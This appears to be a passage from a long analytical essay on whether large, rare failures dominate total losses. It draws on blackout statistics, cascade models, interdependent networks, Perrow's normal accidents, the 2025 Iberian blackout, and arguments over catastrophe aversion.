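A failure can also be large without being system-wide. A 1,000 MW blackout is less than 1% of the roughly 150,000 MW that the Western grid could lose, and the largest one on record was about a fifth of that total. Neither interconnection has ever collapsed completely. The power law might continue up to a total collapse or drop away well before it, and the records don't show which. So the study supports the claim that large failures carry most of the loss, but gives much less support to the claim that system-wide failures do.

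### How well the data support a power law

In the East, the power law fits poorly when blackouts are measured by power lost. The exponent was 0.82, but the fit scored 0.04 on a test where anything below about 0.1 fails. Carreras and colleagues attribute the poor fit to a shortage of large blackouts. That explanation is not entirely convincing, because the Eastern tail contained 204 events, twice as many as the Western tail. When they measured blackouts by the number of customers cut off, the Eastern data passed the test with an exponent of 0.84.

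Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007) developed the test in *Power-law distributions in empirical data* and applied it to 24 data sets that other researchers had thought might follow power laws. One set was the number of customers affected by US blackouts between 1984 and 2002. It passed, with an exponent of 1.3, give or take 0.3, but only about 59 blackouts were large enough to be in the tail. Two other curves fitted about as well: the *log-normal* distribution, in which the logarithm of size follows a bell curve, and a *stretched exponential*, which falls more slowly than an exponential but faster than a power law. Clauset and colleagues couldn't even rule out a plain exponential, and they rated the support for a power law as "moderate".

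Curves that nearly match over the range of the data can differ greatly beyond it. A log-normal distribution can look like a power law across several orders of magnitude in event size and still give the largest events a much lower probability.

Hines and colleagues reported stronger support. They used the same source of blackout reports for 1984 to 2006, merged reports that described a single event, and adjusted sizes for growth in demand. Above about 1,000 MW they found a power-law exponent of 1.2, give or take 0.1, and concluded that there was "virtually no chance" of an exponential distribution. They also described the power law as vastly better than a Weibull curve, a family that includes the stretched exponential. But in their table of results for blackouts above 1,000 MW, both curves pass the test, with scores of 0.76 for the power law and 0.19 for the Weibull, so the power law fits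 better but the Weibull remains plausible.

They also disagree with Carreras and colleagues about duration. They found almost no correlation between size and duration in 223 blackouts above 300 MW. If that is right, a large blackout costs no more per megawatt than a small one, and g is about 1. Both results are uncertain because utilities recorded durations inconsistently, and the time when restoration finished is a poor measure of how long most customers waited.

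The table below shows how much the answer depends on these choices. The last two columns give the contribution of each tenfold step in size divided by that of the step before it, so a value above 1 means that large blackouts dominate.

| Data | Tail exponent | Step ratio if g = 1 | Step ratio if g = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western power lost, Carreras and colleagues | 0.98 | 1.0 | 3.3 |
| Eastern power lost, Carreras and colleagues (poor fit) | 0.82 | 1.5 | 4.8 |
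| North American power lost, Hines and colleagues | 1.2 | 0.6 | 2.0 |
| US customers affected, Clauset and colleagues | 1.3 | 0.5 | 1.6 |

Large blackouts dominate in every row if g = 1.5, but if g = 1 they clearly dominate only in the row with the poor fit, and smaller blackouts matter more in the two continental estimates. Hines and colleagues assumed g = 1, so they recommended giving the largest blackouts nearly as much attention as the smaller ones, which is a weaker conclusion than that the largest carry most of the loss.

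The size of the largest Western blackout, a cascade that cut power to much of the western United States on 10 August 1996, is uncertain. The original database recorded the lost power as zero. Carreras and colleagues corrected it to 30,390 MW from an expert account, while Hines and colleagues list 12,500 MW. If cost grows as lost power raised to the exponent g = 1.5, the blackout is 3.8 times as costly under the higher figure as under the lower one.

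### Local outages

The NERC reports cover large disturbances, so they leave out most power interruptions, such as a falling branch cutting off one street. Hines and colleagues calculated that the reports covered about 0.05 interruptions per US customer per year, or about 4% of the national total of 1.2 or 1.3.

That is a share of the number of interruptions, though, and large events tend to be long. The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) divides the time customers spend without power between "major events", mostly storms, and everything else. The average customer lost power for 11 hours in 2024, according to EIA's *Hurricanes in 2024 led to the most hours without power* (2025), and major events such as Hurricane Helene caused 80% of that. Over an ordinary decade, 2014 to 2023, major events caused nearly four hours a year and routine interruptions about two, so major events accounted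 for roughly two-thirds of the time lost.

These figures partly support the view that large events account for most of the loss. A hurricane may disable most of a coastal network without disabling a large share of the national grid. The balance also varies by place. Customers in South Carolina were without power for nearly 53 hours in 2024, while those in Arizona and Massachusetts were without it for less than two. A badly maintained network can lose more through everyday failures than a good one loses in disasters. In Puerto Rico, routine interruptions alone left the average customer without power for 36 hours in 2025 (EIA, 2026), more than three times the average US customer's total from all causes in 2024, a bad hurricane year.

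Local outages can also have heavy tails. Ahmad and Dobson (2026), in *Quantifying resilience for distribution system customers with SALEDI*, studied five US utilities and treated outages that overlapped in time as one event. They measured each event by the minutes of supply lost, divided by the number of customers served. The tail exponents ranged from 0.71 to 1.44. This measure already includes duration, so g = 1 if each lost minute costs the same. In that case, large events dominate the total cost at the three utilities with exponents below 1. At the fourth, with an exponent of 1.07, the steps contribute almost equally. Smaller events contribute more at the fifth, a mainly urban network around Boston. *Measuring outage resilience in a distribution system with the number of outages* (2026) also finds an approximate power law in the number of separate outages per event.

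Many of the missing local outages happen together in storms, so it would be a mistake to count them all as dispersed losses. Ahmad and Dobson's statistical tests couldn't distinguish a power law from a log-normal distribution here either, even though each utility had thousands of events.

The choice between those two curves can greatly change how much data is needed to estimate an average. Ahmad and Dobson calculated how many large events it would take to estimate the average yearly loss from such events to within about 10%, assuming that the worst possible blackout would cut off every customer for a month. The urban utility, with about 40 large events a year, would need 18,000 events (roughly 450 years of records) under a power law and 800 events (roughly 20 years) under a log-normal. A utility in the north-east with a heavier tail would need about 160,000 events, or some 1,200 years of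 records, under either curve.

One proposal is to average the logarithms of the losses from large events. This gives a stable figure within two to five years, which is useful for tracking whether a network is improving. However, it doesn't measure the expected loss, because doubling the smallest of these losses raises the average as much as doubling the largest.

An earlier letter, *Logarithmic resilience risk metrics that address the huge variations in blackout cost* (Ahmad and Dobson, 2025), reported exponents between 0.73 and 1.47 for the cost of outages. Ahmad and Dobson calculated cost by multiplying the hours lost by a fixed amount, so these exponents aren't independent confirmation. The letter does help explain the advice against expected shortfall. *Value at risk*, the loss that only a given percentage of events exceed, remains usable with heavy tails because it depends on how many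 events are above a threshold. Expected shortfall also depends on how far above it they are, and a single event can change that completely.

### Losses outside the power grid

Where size measures harm directly, as with deaths or money, g = 1, and each tenfold step up in size adds more to total harm than the last if the tail exponent is below 1. Clauset and colleagues found an exponent of 0.7 for wars between 1816 and 1980, measured by battle deaths relative to the population of the countries involved, so each step adds about twice as much as the last. For deaths in terrorist attacks, they found an exponent of 1.4, so each step adds only 40% as much. In both cases, a log-normal distribution was also plausible.

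*Operational losses* are what banks lose through fraud, mistakes and failed systems. A handbook of operational risk by Peters and Shevchenko, which Ahmad and Dobson cite, deals mainly with tail exponents above 1. Such losses have a finite average, and each step up in size contributes less to it than the one before. At an exponent of 1.2, though, the largest 1% of losses still make up nearly half the total. If a bank's exponent is below 1, the average depends mostly on the largest loss the bank could suffer, which is hard to estimate from its own past losses.

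The modest size of cyber catastrophes so far is only weak evidence against a heavy tail of losses, though it is commonly used to argue that the fear of much larger ones is exaggerated. Suppose losses follow a power law with an exponent of 1, and compare two equally long periods with the same frequency of incidents. The chance that the second period brings a loss at least ten times as large as the worst of the first is 1 in 11. People who expected nothing far worse than the past would therefore be right ten times out of eleven, yet the remaining case could account for much of the long-run loss. Such a jump would be extremely unlikely with an exponential tail, but we would usually see a modest record with either kind of tail. The calculation assumes that the risk stays the same, which is doubtful for technology that changes as quickly as software.

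### What data would settle the matter

The standard error of an estimated tail exponent a is about a/√n, where n is the number of events in the tail. The 102 Western blackouts give an error of 0.10, and halving it would take about 400 blackouts, or nearly 90 years of records at the same rate. Combining records from several countries would be quicker than waiting for more blackouts, provided their grids have similar tails.

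Better cost data would help sooner. At g = 1.5, all the exponents measured for the large grids imply that large blackouts dominate, so a more precise exponent would hardly change the conclusion, whereas at g = 1 small differences in the exponent change the answer. It would therefore be most useful to record how many customers were still without power at each hour of a blackout, and what the interruption cost them. Utilities could start doing this now, and could reconstruct some past blackouts from their own logs.

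The record would also have to measure every failure, from a single transformer to the whole grid, in the same units. Analysts could then add up the losses in each range of sizes without joining a national database of large disturbances to separate statistics on local ones. Eto, LaCommare and colleagues describe work towards part of this, with separate measures for interruptions that begin in local distribution networks and in the high-voltage system. If the whole grid had never failed, even a complete record couldn't show how often it would, so analysts would still need a model to estimate the share of the loss due to total collapse.

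## The case that structure turns small faults into large failures

Supporters of the third view hold that the same small fault can be trivial in one system and disastrous in another, depending on how the elements are connected and how much spare capacity they have. Researchers can use a model of how failures spread to find the conditions that would allow a collapse, even if none has happened before. The simplest such model dates from the 19th century, when mathematicians used it to work out how quickly family names die out.

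### How far a failure spreads

In a *branching process*, failures come in stages. The first failure causes a few others, each of those causes a few more, and so on. The number that each failure causes varies by chance, and its average is the propagation rate, written m. One initial failure leads on average to m failures in the next stage, then m², then m³. Dobson, Carreras and colleagues (2004), in *Complex Systems Analysis of Series of Blackouts*, used this rule as a simplified picture of a spreading blackout. If m is below 1, the stages shrink, and the average total, including the first failure, is

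1 + m + m² + m³ + … = 1/(1 − m)

The average cascade has 2 failures at m = 0.5, 10 at m = 0.9 and 100 at m = 0.99, but individual cascades vary widely. The table is based on the assumptions that the number of failures each failure directly causes follows a Poisson distribution, the standard choice for counts of independent chance events, and that the system is large enough that a cascade never runs out of elements.

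| Propagation rate m | Average number of failures | Standard deviation | Chance that the first failure causes no others | Chance of more than 1,000 failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 61% | practically zero |
| 0.9 | 10 | 30 | 41% | about 1 in 100,000 |
| 0.99 | 100 | about 1,000 | 37% | about 1 in 60 |
| 1 | infinite | infinite | 37% | about 1 in 40 |

Raising m from 0.9 to 0.99 makes the average cascade 10 times as large, but it makes a cascade of more than 1,000 failures about 1,700 times as likely. Someone who watched only a few cascades might not notice the change, because around four in ten stop at the first failure at either value.

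For large r, the probability of exactly r failures is roughly proportional to

r^(−1.5) × e^(−r/r₀), where r₀ = 1/(m − 1 − ln m)

Well below r₀, the first factor dominates and cascade sizes follow a power law. Far above r₀, the second factor makes larger cascades exponentially rarer. The changeover point r₀ is about 190 failures at m = 0.9 and about 20,000 at m = 0.99. At m = 1 it is infinite, which leaves a pure power law with a tail exponent of 0.5. *Complex systems analysis of series of blackouts* (Dobson, Carreras and colleagues, 2007) points out that a very wide class of branching processes has the same exponent at this *critical point*. If m is above 1, a cascade can still die out early by chance, but otherwise it grows until almost nothing is left to fail.

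In a power grid, m depends on how heavily the lines and other components are loaded. When a line fails, its power moves to other lines, and those already near their limits may fail too. Dobson and colleagues illustrate this with a model of 1,000 identical elements, each of which fails if its load exceeds 1. Each run starts with the same small disturbance, and every failure adds 0.0004 to the load of each other element. With an average initial load of 0.6, m is 0.5, and nothing fails in 61% of cases. At 0.8, m reaches 1 and a power law appears in the distribution of cascade sizes. At 0.9, m is 2, and all 1,000 elements fail in 80% of cases, because any cascade that reaches an intermediate size at that load continues until every element has failed.

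More realistic simulations partly support this picture. In a University of Manchester model of a European grid with 1,000 nodes, the average blackout grew sharply at a certain load, and blackout sizes followed a power law at that load. In a model of the western American grid, the increase was more gradual. Dobson and colleagues say researchers still have to confirm how well such simple models match real cascades. They suggest that operators monitor m and keep it safely below 1. However, this would certainly reduce the power the grid carries, while the disasters it guards against are rare, so they consider it premature to assume that operating near the critical point is wrong.

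### Why the size of the first fault says little about the loss

*How big is too big?* (Tessone, Garas and colleagues, 2012) studies the fault that starts a cascade. In its model, each element carries a load equal to a fixed fraction of its capacity, and the unused capacity is its safety margin. An initial shock makes one element fail, and its load passes in equal shares to its K neighbours. Any neighbour that can't carry the extra load also fails and passes its own load on.

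For large shocks, the outcome depends mainly on the number of neighbours each element has, K, multiplied by the safety margin. With four neighbours and a margin of 50%, the product is 2. The capacity an element needs to survive halves with each step away from the first failure, so doubling the shock spreads the failures only about one step further. With a margin of 20%, the product is 0.8, so the capacity needed grows with each step, and a shock large enough to start the process brings down the whole network. Changing the size of the shock by 10% to 50% altered the final share of failed elements only slightly.

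In one set of simulations, 1,000 elements had safety margins of only 0.2%. If each element had fewer than about 500 neighbours, a single chance failure always brought down the whole system, because each neighbour's share of the failed element's load exceeded its margin. With more neighbours, the shares were small enough for some elements to survive. Extra links therefore made the system safer, even though failures spread through links.

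A simulation of US air traffic gives a similar result. *A Self-Organized Criticality Model of Extreme Events and Cascading Disasters* (Salvaña, Bolingot and Tangonan, 2025) varied how much of a failed airport's load moved to other airports. When half the load moved, no cascade went beyond 16 airports, whether the network relied on a few hubs, many direct routes or separate regions. When 99% moved, the chance of a system-wide failure was 37% for the hub network, 62% for the direct-route network and 33% for the regional one. The share of load passed on mattered more than the layout, and the hubs were less dangerous than one might expect.

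The size of the first fault still matters. In a branching process with m below 1, doubling the initial failures doubles the total. There can also be a threshold. Schweitzer (2026), in *Resilience*, describes a system as fairly stable below a critical size of shock and breaking down abruptly above it. Near such a threshold, a slightly larger fault can be enough to cause a breakdown. In the model by Tessone and colleagues, a shock of almost 30% of the network's total spare capacity could bring down a tree-shaped network, while a flat lattice could withstand almost 60%.

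### Three explanations of heavy-tailed blackouts

A branching process has a power law only when m is close to 1, and engineers don't design grids to meet that condition. One explanation is that grids drift toward that value. In *self-organized criticality*, a system's own slow changes keep it near its critical point. The standard example, from the physicist Per Bak and colleagues, is a sandpile that grows one grain at a time. Its slope steepens until grains start to slide, and avalanches of all sizes then keep it close to the angle at which the next one can begin.

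For grids, Dobson and colleagues propose that growing demand acts like the added sand, and upgrades after blackouts act like the avalanches. While a grid has plenty of spare capacity, blackouts are rare and using more of that capacity is profitable, but once too little is left, blackouts become frequent and the owners invest in upgrades. They tested the idea with a simulation called OPA. On each simulated day, demand grows slightly and some lines fail at random, which can overload others. The lines involved in any blackout then get slightly higher limits. The simulated grid settled near its critical point without anyone setting it there, and the sizes of its blackouts followed a power law. This suggests a worrying possibility that measures against small blackouts might eventually lead to more large ones.

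The simulation shows that such a mechanism could work, but a power law in real data doesn't prove that it does. Salvaña and colleagues plotted the number of US airports disrupted on logarithmic scales, found that a straight line fitted well, and concluded that the air traffic network is in a self-organized critical state. But as with blackouts, a log-normal distribution could fit about as well. The size of cascades in their simulations also depended heavily on the share of load passed on, which they chose themselves. A self-organizing system would have to reach the right value on its own.

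Jean Carlson and John Doyle offered a second explanation in *Highly Optimized Tolerance* (1999): power laws can result from good design. Suppose a fault starts in district i of a grid with probability pᵢ, and planners give that district rᵢ units of protection, such as switches that isolate a fault. If the loss is 1/rᵢ, the expected loss is

p₁/r₁ + p₂/r₂ + … + pₙ/rₙ

With a fixed total amount of protection, this sum is smallest when each rᵢ is proportional to the square root of pᵢ. If faults are 100 times as likely in one district as in another, the first should get 10 times as much protection, so its blackouts will be a tenth the size of the second's.

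If two districts have fault probabilities of 10% and 0.1%, planners with 11 units of protection minimize expected loss by giving 10 units to the first district and 1 to the second. Compared with an equal division, this reduces the expected loss by 40% but makes the largest possible blackout 5.5 times as big. So planners who follow the first view and minimize expected loss can produce the rare large failures emphasized in the second.

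With many districts whose blackout sizes are evenly spread, this rule gives a power law with a tail exponent of 1. Stubna and Fowler, whose work Dobson and colleagues summarize, applied it to the North American blackout records. The model could fit both the power lost and the number of customers cut off, and it fitted better when they allowed for some badly placed protection. These fits are weaker support than they seem, because the model has two adjustable parameters even before this change. The exponent of 1 also depends on the assumption that blackouts spread along a line, as a fire burns along a hedge. In a real grid, when one power line fails, the flow of power changes everywhere, so the next failure may be far away.

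*Emergence of Scale-Free Blackout Sizes in Power Grids* (Nesti, Sloothaak and Zwart, 2020) gives a third explanation, which attributes the distribution of blackout sizes to that of city sizes and needs neither a critical point nor an optimal design. City sizes follow a power law, and larger cities use more electricity. In the paper's model, one line fails, others become overloaded, and the grid may split into islands. If a very large city ends up on an island with too little generation, the power lost is roughly proportional to the city's size. Blackout sizes therefore have the same tail exponent as city sizes. Simulations of artificial networks and of the German transmission grid supported this result. Stronger lines would make large blackouts less frequent but wouldn't change the exponent.

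The city-size explanation gives the least support to the view that structure determines how large failures become. Under this explanation, failures still have to spread before a grid splits, but the largest losses occur because some elements are much larger than others, much as a few giant firms can dominate the fluctuations of an economy.

### Observations that would tell the explanations apart

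All three explanations predict power laws, so fitting the same blackout records more precisely won't distinguish between them. Each also implies something else that researchers could check.

| Explanation | What we would expect to see | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Self-organized criticality | The propagation rate is close to 1 and returns there after upgrades | The tail stays just as heavy for decades after demand stops growing, although upgrades continue |
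| Highly optimized tolerance | Large blackouts start with kinds of fault that planners thought unlikely | Large blackouts mostly start with common faults that planners had prepared for |
| City sizes | Blackout and city exponents match, country by country | The tail is equally heavy when researchers count failed lines instead of lost power |

The evidence so far is mixed. In the data that Clauset and colleagues analysed, US cities have a tail exponent of 1.37, close to the 1.3 for customers affected by blackouts. The margin of error for blackouts would also allow an exponent of 1, however, and the figure of 0.98 for power lost in the West agrees better with highly optimized tolerance. A branching process at its critical point has an exponent of 0.5, well below both blackout figures. This comparison is less direct, because 0.5 refers to the number of failed elements and a failed line doesn't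 always leave customers without power.

The number of failed lines is a better test, because city sizes don't directly explain why many lines should fail at once. Dobson and colleagues cite an analysis of 20 years of North American events in which several lines failed together, and heavy-tailed curves fitted those counts reasonably well. At least some of the heavy tail therefore probably comes from the way failures spread. The explanations can also be true together, since a grid near its critical point could supply cities of very unequal size, and engineers could have put most of its protection where faults are common.

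The simulation of self-organized criticality depends on steadily growing demand, which Dobson and colleagues put at about 2% a year. If demand stayed flat for long while utilities kept upgrading after blackouts, safety margins should widen and the largest blackouts should become rarer. Under the city-size explanation, the exponent should not change. This natural experiment may already be under way, but seeing the difference would take decades of records unless researchers combined data from several countries where demand stopped growing at different times.

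### Two networks that need each other

In September 2003 a blackout hit most of Italy. It stranded 30,000 passengers on trains and led to the cancellation of all flights (Liu, Li and colleagues, *Network Resilience*, 2020). The blackout motivated *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (2010), by Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues. Power stations need a communication network to control them, and communication nodes need electricity, so failures can pass back and forth between the two systems.

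Their model has two random networks of the same size. Each node in one depends on a partner in the other, and both fail if either does. A node also fails if it loses its connection to the largest cluster in its own network. When some nodes in the first network fail, their partners in the second fail too, which cuts other nodes there off from the largest cluster. Those nodes then fail along with their partners in the first network, and so on until the damage stops spreading or nothing is left.

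Let p be the share of nodes that survive the initial damage, k the average number of links per node within a network, and P the share still working at the end. A node has no link to the working cluster with probability e^(−kP). A single network therefore satisfies

P = p(1 − e^(−kP))

With two networks, a node and its partner must both be connected, so the bracket appears twice:

P = p(1 − e^(−kP))²

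The square explains why the pair collapses abruptly. When P is small, the right-hand side is about pkP for a single network and about pk²P² for two. A single network can therefore sustain a small cluster as long as p is above 1/k, and the cluster shrinks smoothly to nothing as p falls toward that value. For two networks, pk²P² is much smaller than P, so a small cluster can't survive, and the system either keeps a large one or loses everything. The second equation has a solution above zero only if p is at least 2.4554/k.

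With k = 4, the thresholds are 0.25 for one network and 0.614 for two. So a single network keeps a large connected cluster until 75% of its nodes have failed, while the pair collapses after about 39% have failed.

| Share of nodes that fail at first | Still working, single network | Still working, two interdependent networks |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 65% | 56% |
| 38% | 55% | 37% |
| 40% | 53% | none |
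| 75% | none | none |

Just before the collapse, 31% of the pair's nodes still work, so the visible damage gives little warning that the collapse is near.

However, the model makes strong assumptions. Every node depends completely on exactly one partner, no node has a battery or other backup, and a node works whenever it is connected to the main cluster. Real power lines fail because of the current flowing through them, and a grid can break into islands that keep running.

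In *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependence* (2017), Korkali, Veneman and colleagues compared a model based on connections alone with three models that calculated the flow of power and included the benefits of communication. Operators who can see a cascade developing can reduce generation or cut off some customers to relieve overloaded lines. In all but the most extreme of the three, more coupling between the power and communication networks made the system less vulnerable, the opposite of what the connections-only model implied.

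I think Korkali and colleagues have the better case for power grids, because their models include both how lines actually fail and the reason for connecting the networks. But their result depends on limiting how failures pass between the networks, for example with backup power for communication equipment. Without that protection, the abrupt collapse in the simpler model remains a reasonable warning.

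### Perrow's normal accidents

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), a study prompted by the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued without equations that two structural properties together make some serious accidents unavoidable.

In a system with *interactive complexity*, parts affect each other in ways that the designers didn't plan and the operators can't immediately understand. At Three Mile Island, a valve stuck open while an indicator light suggested that it had closed. The operators thought the reactor had too much cooling water and reduced the supply, although it was losing water. In a system with *tight coupling*, one step follows another quickly, in a fixed order and with little slack. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because a mistake in one department rarely forces immediate changes elsewhere. A dam is tightly coupled,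 but people understand fairly well how its parts interact.

A system that is both complex and tightly coupled will sometimes combine several small failures into a large one before anyone understands what is happening. Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they follow from the nature of the system, even if they are rare. He also saw no fully satisfactory way to manage such systems, because complexity requires people on the spot who are free to investigate and improvise, while tight coupling requires strict central procedures that everyone follows immediately.

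Of Perrow's two properties, tight coupling resembles a small safety margin in the mathematical models, and complexity means that the modeller doesn't know all the links. The theory can therefore help explain why an analysis might miss a route to disaster, but it gives no probability for one. Analysts can also disagree about which systems are complex. Perrow classed power grids, like dams, as tightly coupled systems with relatively simple interactions. Other researchers argue that well-run organisations can operate hazardous systems with very few accidents.

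### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

All of mainland Spain and Portugal lost power at 12:33 on 28 April 2025. ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, set up a panel of 49 experts from grid operators and regulators to investigate, and the panel published its final report in March 2026. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) describes it as the most severe European blackout in over 20 years and the first in which high voltage drove the cascade.

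Lightly loaded power lines produce *reactive power*, which moves back and forth in an alternating-current network without delivering energy. Too much of it raises the voltage, so generators and devices called shunt reactors have to absorb the excess. If a generator disconnects while absorbing reactive power, the voltage rises further and can trigger the automatic protection of other generators.

The table combines the times in ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) with details from Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*.

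| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03–12:22 | Power flows oscillate twice. Operators reduce exports and reconnect lines, which calms the oscillations but raises the voltage. |
| From 12:32:00 | Large renewable plants reduce output by about 500 MW, and smaller ones reduce output or disconnect, losing another 208 MW. The voltage rises quickly. |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, and 355 MW of generation is lost. |
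| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz disconnect, with a loss of 727 MW. |
| 12:33:17–12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in several provinces disconnect, with a loss of 928 MW. |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to fall out of step with the rest of the European grid. |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect. |
| 12:33:24 | The last link, a direct-current line to France, stops carrying power, and the grid collapses. |

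Spain lost 25,638 MW of demand and Portugal 5,900 MW, according to Digital Substation, a trade website. The total is about 89 times the 355 MW lost in the first large disconnection. Each of the three main steps removed more generation than the one before, and the gap between them shrank from 19 seconds to about one second. We would expect this pattern if the propagation rate were above 1, but one event isn't enough to estimate an average.

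The first disconnection also happened at a voltage the wider network could tolerate. ENTSO-E's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025) reports 417.9 kV on the high-voltage side of the Granada transformer, below even the 420 kV limit that most of Europe uses. The panel found that many plants had protection settings that broke the rules or didn't suit the grid, so some disconnected too early.

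Even correct settings would have left little safety margin. Spain allowed voltages of up to 435 kV on its 400 kV network, while generators only had to stay connected up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on when they had entered service. The margin was therefore either zero or about 1%. In the model by Tessone and colleagues, margins this thin allow one failure to bring down a whole network unless very many neighbours share the failed element's load.

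Several other safeguards failed together. Spanish rules had renewable plants absorb reactive power in fixed proportion to their output, so when output fell, they absorbed less just as the grid needed them to absorb more. This was a common cause because it affected plants across the country in the same way. Some conventional power stations also absorbed less than the rules required. Operators had switched off some shunt reactors when the voltage dipped during the oscillations, and only about 58% of the reactors' capacity was connected at 12:32. Staff had to switch the rest on by hand and didn't have time to do it.

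The automatic defences worked as designed but couldn't stop the cascade. They disconnect customers when there is too little generation, the more familiar danger. But disconnecting customers takes load off the lines, which tends to push the voltage up.

The official scale for grid incidents gave little indication of the danger before the collapse. According to a section of the panel's report, reproduced in the blog post *Informe final sobre el apagón* (2026), the voltage in Spain was more than 10% above its nominal level for 16 seconds. The scale counts a voltage violation only after 30 seconds. The earlier oscillations didn't meet any of the scale's criteria either.

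The disconnected lines to France were also the boundary of the failure. Apart from a small area of south-west France, the rest of Europe had no significant disturbance. The blackout was system-wide for Spain and Portugal, but not for the continental grid they belong to.

The collapse took about 90 seconds, but restoring power took up to 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain. The transmission operators' communication systems kept working, but voice communications failed at local distribution companies and power stations. The link between electricity and communications only slowed the recovery here, whereas in the model by Buldyrev and colleagues it drives the collapse.

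The blackout supports Perrow's general argument more than his view that grids interact in simple ways. A sensible response to the oscillations helped create a second problem, and the final stage was too fast for anyone to intervene. The blackout also partly fits highly optimized tolerance, since the defences suited a familiar danger better than an unusual one. But the danger wasn't completely new. Power Magazine reports that the panel found very similar root causes behind a 2024 incident in south-east Europe.

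The event fits less well with models in which heavy loading pushes a grid towards its critical point. Lightly loaded lines were part of the cause, so limiting how much power they carried would not have prevented it. It was still a cascade, because each failure increased the stress on the rest of the grid, but the stress was high voltage rather than overload. A propagation rate estimated from past overloads could therefore have looked safe.

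Perrow's claim that such accidents are unavoidable gets less support. In the panel's simulations, a larger reserve of reactive power could have prevented the cascade. More spinning generators, which help steady the frequency, would not have kept Spain and Portugal synchronized with the rest of Europe. The panel recommended three changes that use existing technology: Spain should adopt the European voltage limit of 420 kV, switch its shunt reactors automatically and have renewable plants respond directly to voltage.

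The panel didn't assign blame. Spain's competition and energy regulator, the CNMC, opened proceedings against the grid operator and several power companies. By early December 2026 it had calculated its first penalties, for minor infringements, according to El Español's *La CNMC ya tiene cuantificadas las primeras sanciones por el apagón* (2026).

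## The case that one catastrophe is worse than the same harm spread out

Unlike the first three views, which concern how much a system loses and why, the fourth concerns how much a given loss matters. Its supporters would still prefer system A to system B if an analyst had counted every consequence and found the same expected loss for both. Most of the debate is about deaths. Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1984) asked in *Modeling the societal impact of fatal accidents* how society should weigh one accident that kills N people against N accidents that each kill one.

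### Giving large accidents extra weight

One answer is to give an accident with N deaths a social cost of

N^a

If a = 1, every death counts equally. If a is above 1, one large accident is worse than the same number of separate deaths. Somebody chooses this weight, whereas researchers estimate the tail exponent from data. Slovic and colleagues discussed proposals to set a at 1.2, 2 and 3. In *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, Rheinberger and Treich (2016) write that nuclear engineers began to argue in the 1970s that the public must be averse to catastrophes, because it seemed to accept everyday hazards but worried about possible disasters.

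| Value of a | One accident with 100 deaths counts as | One accident with 1,000 deaths counts as |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 separate deaths | 1,000 separate deaths |
| 1.2 | 251 | 3,981 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 1 million |
| 3 | 1 million | 1 billion |

An exponent of 3 is hard to defend at these sizes, since an accident that kills 1,000 people would count as much as about an eighth of the world's population dying separately. Even an exponent of 1.2 would imply that a government should be willing to let 250 people die separately to prevent one accident that kills 100.

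The formula also requires someone to decide where one accident ends and the next begins. Suppose each failure in systems A and B is a death, and a = 2. B scores 0.01 × 10,000², or 1 million a year. A scores 100 if each death is a separate accident, but about 10,000 if the year's deaths count as one total. So B is either 10,000 times or about 100 times as bad as A. How to group deaths is no clearer in real cases. Linnerooth-Buyer (1993), in *The Social Mismanagement of Risk?*, asks whether 100 deaths in a plane crash are any more of a disaster than 100 deaths from exposure to asbestos.

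Rheinberger and Treich avoid this problem by comparing the probabilities of every possible total. One risk is more catastrophic than another if it can be produced from the other by shifting probability from middling death tolls to lower and higher ones without changing the average. Catastrophe aversion means preferring the less catastrophic risk. Every such shift raises the variance, but a higher variance isn't enough to make a risk more catastrophic, so some pairs of risks have no ranking. By this definition, B is more catastrophic than A. It makes no difference whether the deaths have a common cause or happen on the same day.

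### Further harm after a large event

The US President and Vice President don't fly together. If each flight has a one-in-a-million chance of crashing, the expected number of deaths is the same whether they share a plane or not, but flying separately cuts the chance of losing both from one in a million to one in a trillion.

In 1968 the economist Thomas Schelling described a family of four who must fly and can choose among four aircraft, one of which is defective, but they don't know which. If they split up, exactly one of them will die. If they fly together, there is a one-in-four chance that all of them die, and otherwise nobody does. The expected number of deaths is one either way. Schelling thought society should encourage them to fly together, because hardly anyone would be left to grieve.

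In both cases, the choice depends on how the deaths would affect other people, which favours separate planes for the leaders and a shared one for the family. It therefore helps to distinguish two claims. The *further-harm claim* is that a large event does damage beyond the deaths or failures themselves, for example by destroying a community's ability to recover. The *concentration claim* is that the same total harm is worse when it occurs in a single event, even if nothing else differs.

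An example by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, which Rheinberger and Treich quote, makes a powerful case for further harm. A government can remove any of three risks at the same cost:

- a one-in-a-million chance that 200 million people die
- a 50% chance that 400 people die
- the certain death of 200 people

Each risk has an expected toll of 200 deaths. Sunstein would prioritize the one-in-a-million risk, because losing 200 million people, about two-thirds of the US population when he wrote, would harm society far more than a million times as much as losing 200.

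Hospitals, courts and food suppliers carry on much as before after 200 deaths, but few of them could after 200 million, and many survivors would probably die as well. Rheinberger and Treich point out that the courts might not be working after a large asteroid impact, and that the Maldives could hardly insure themselves against the loss of their islands. On a smaller scale, a company that causes a huge accident may not have enough money to compensate the victims. The extreme case is human extinction, after which nobody is left to recover. The judge Richard Posner valued that loss at $336 quadrillion by multiplying 12 billion lives by $28 million each, a deliberately high figure meant to reflect the horror of the event. Others, including the philosopher Nick Bostrom, consider even that total much too low.

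All of this extra damage belongs in the expected loss, so it doesn't support the concentration claim. *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2006) bases the case for precautions on three grounds: people sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of catastrophic losses, politicians put off measures that cost money now and bring benefits much later, and some probabilities are unknown. Someone who thinks each death counts equally could accept all three, so Sunstein's principle doesn't seem to need the concentration claim either.

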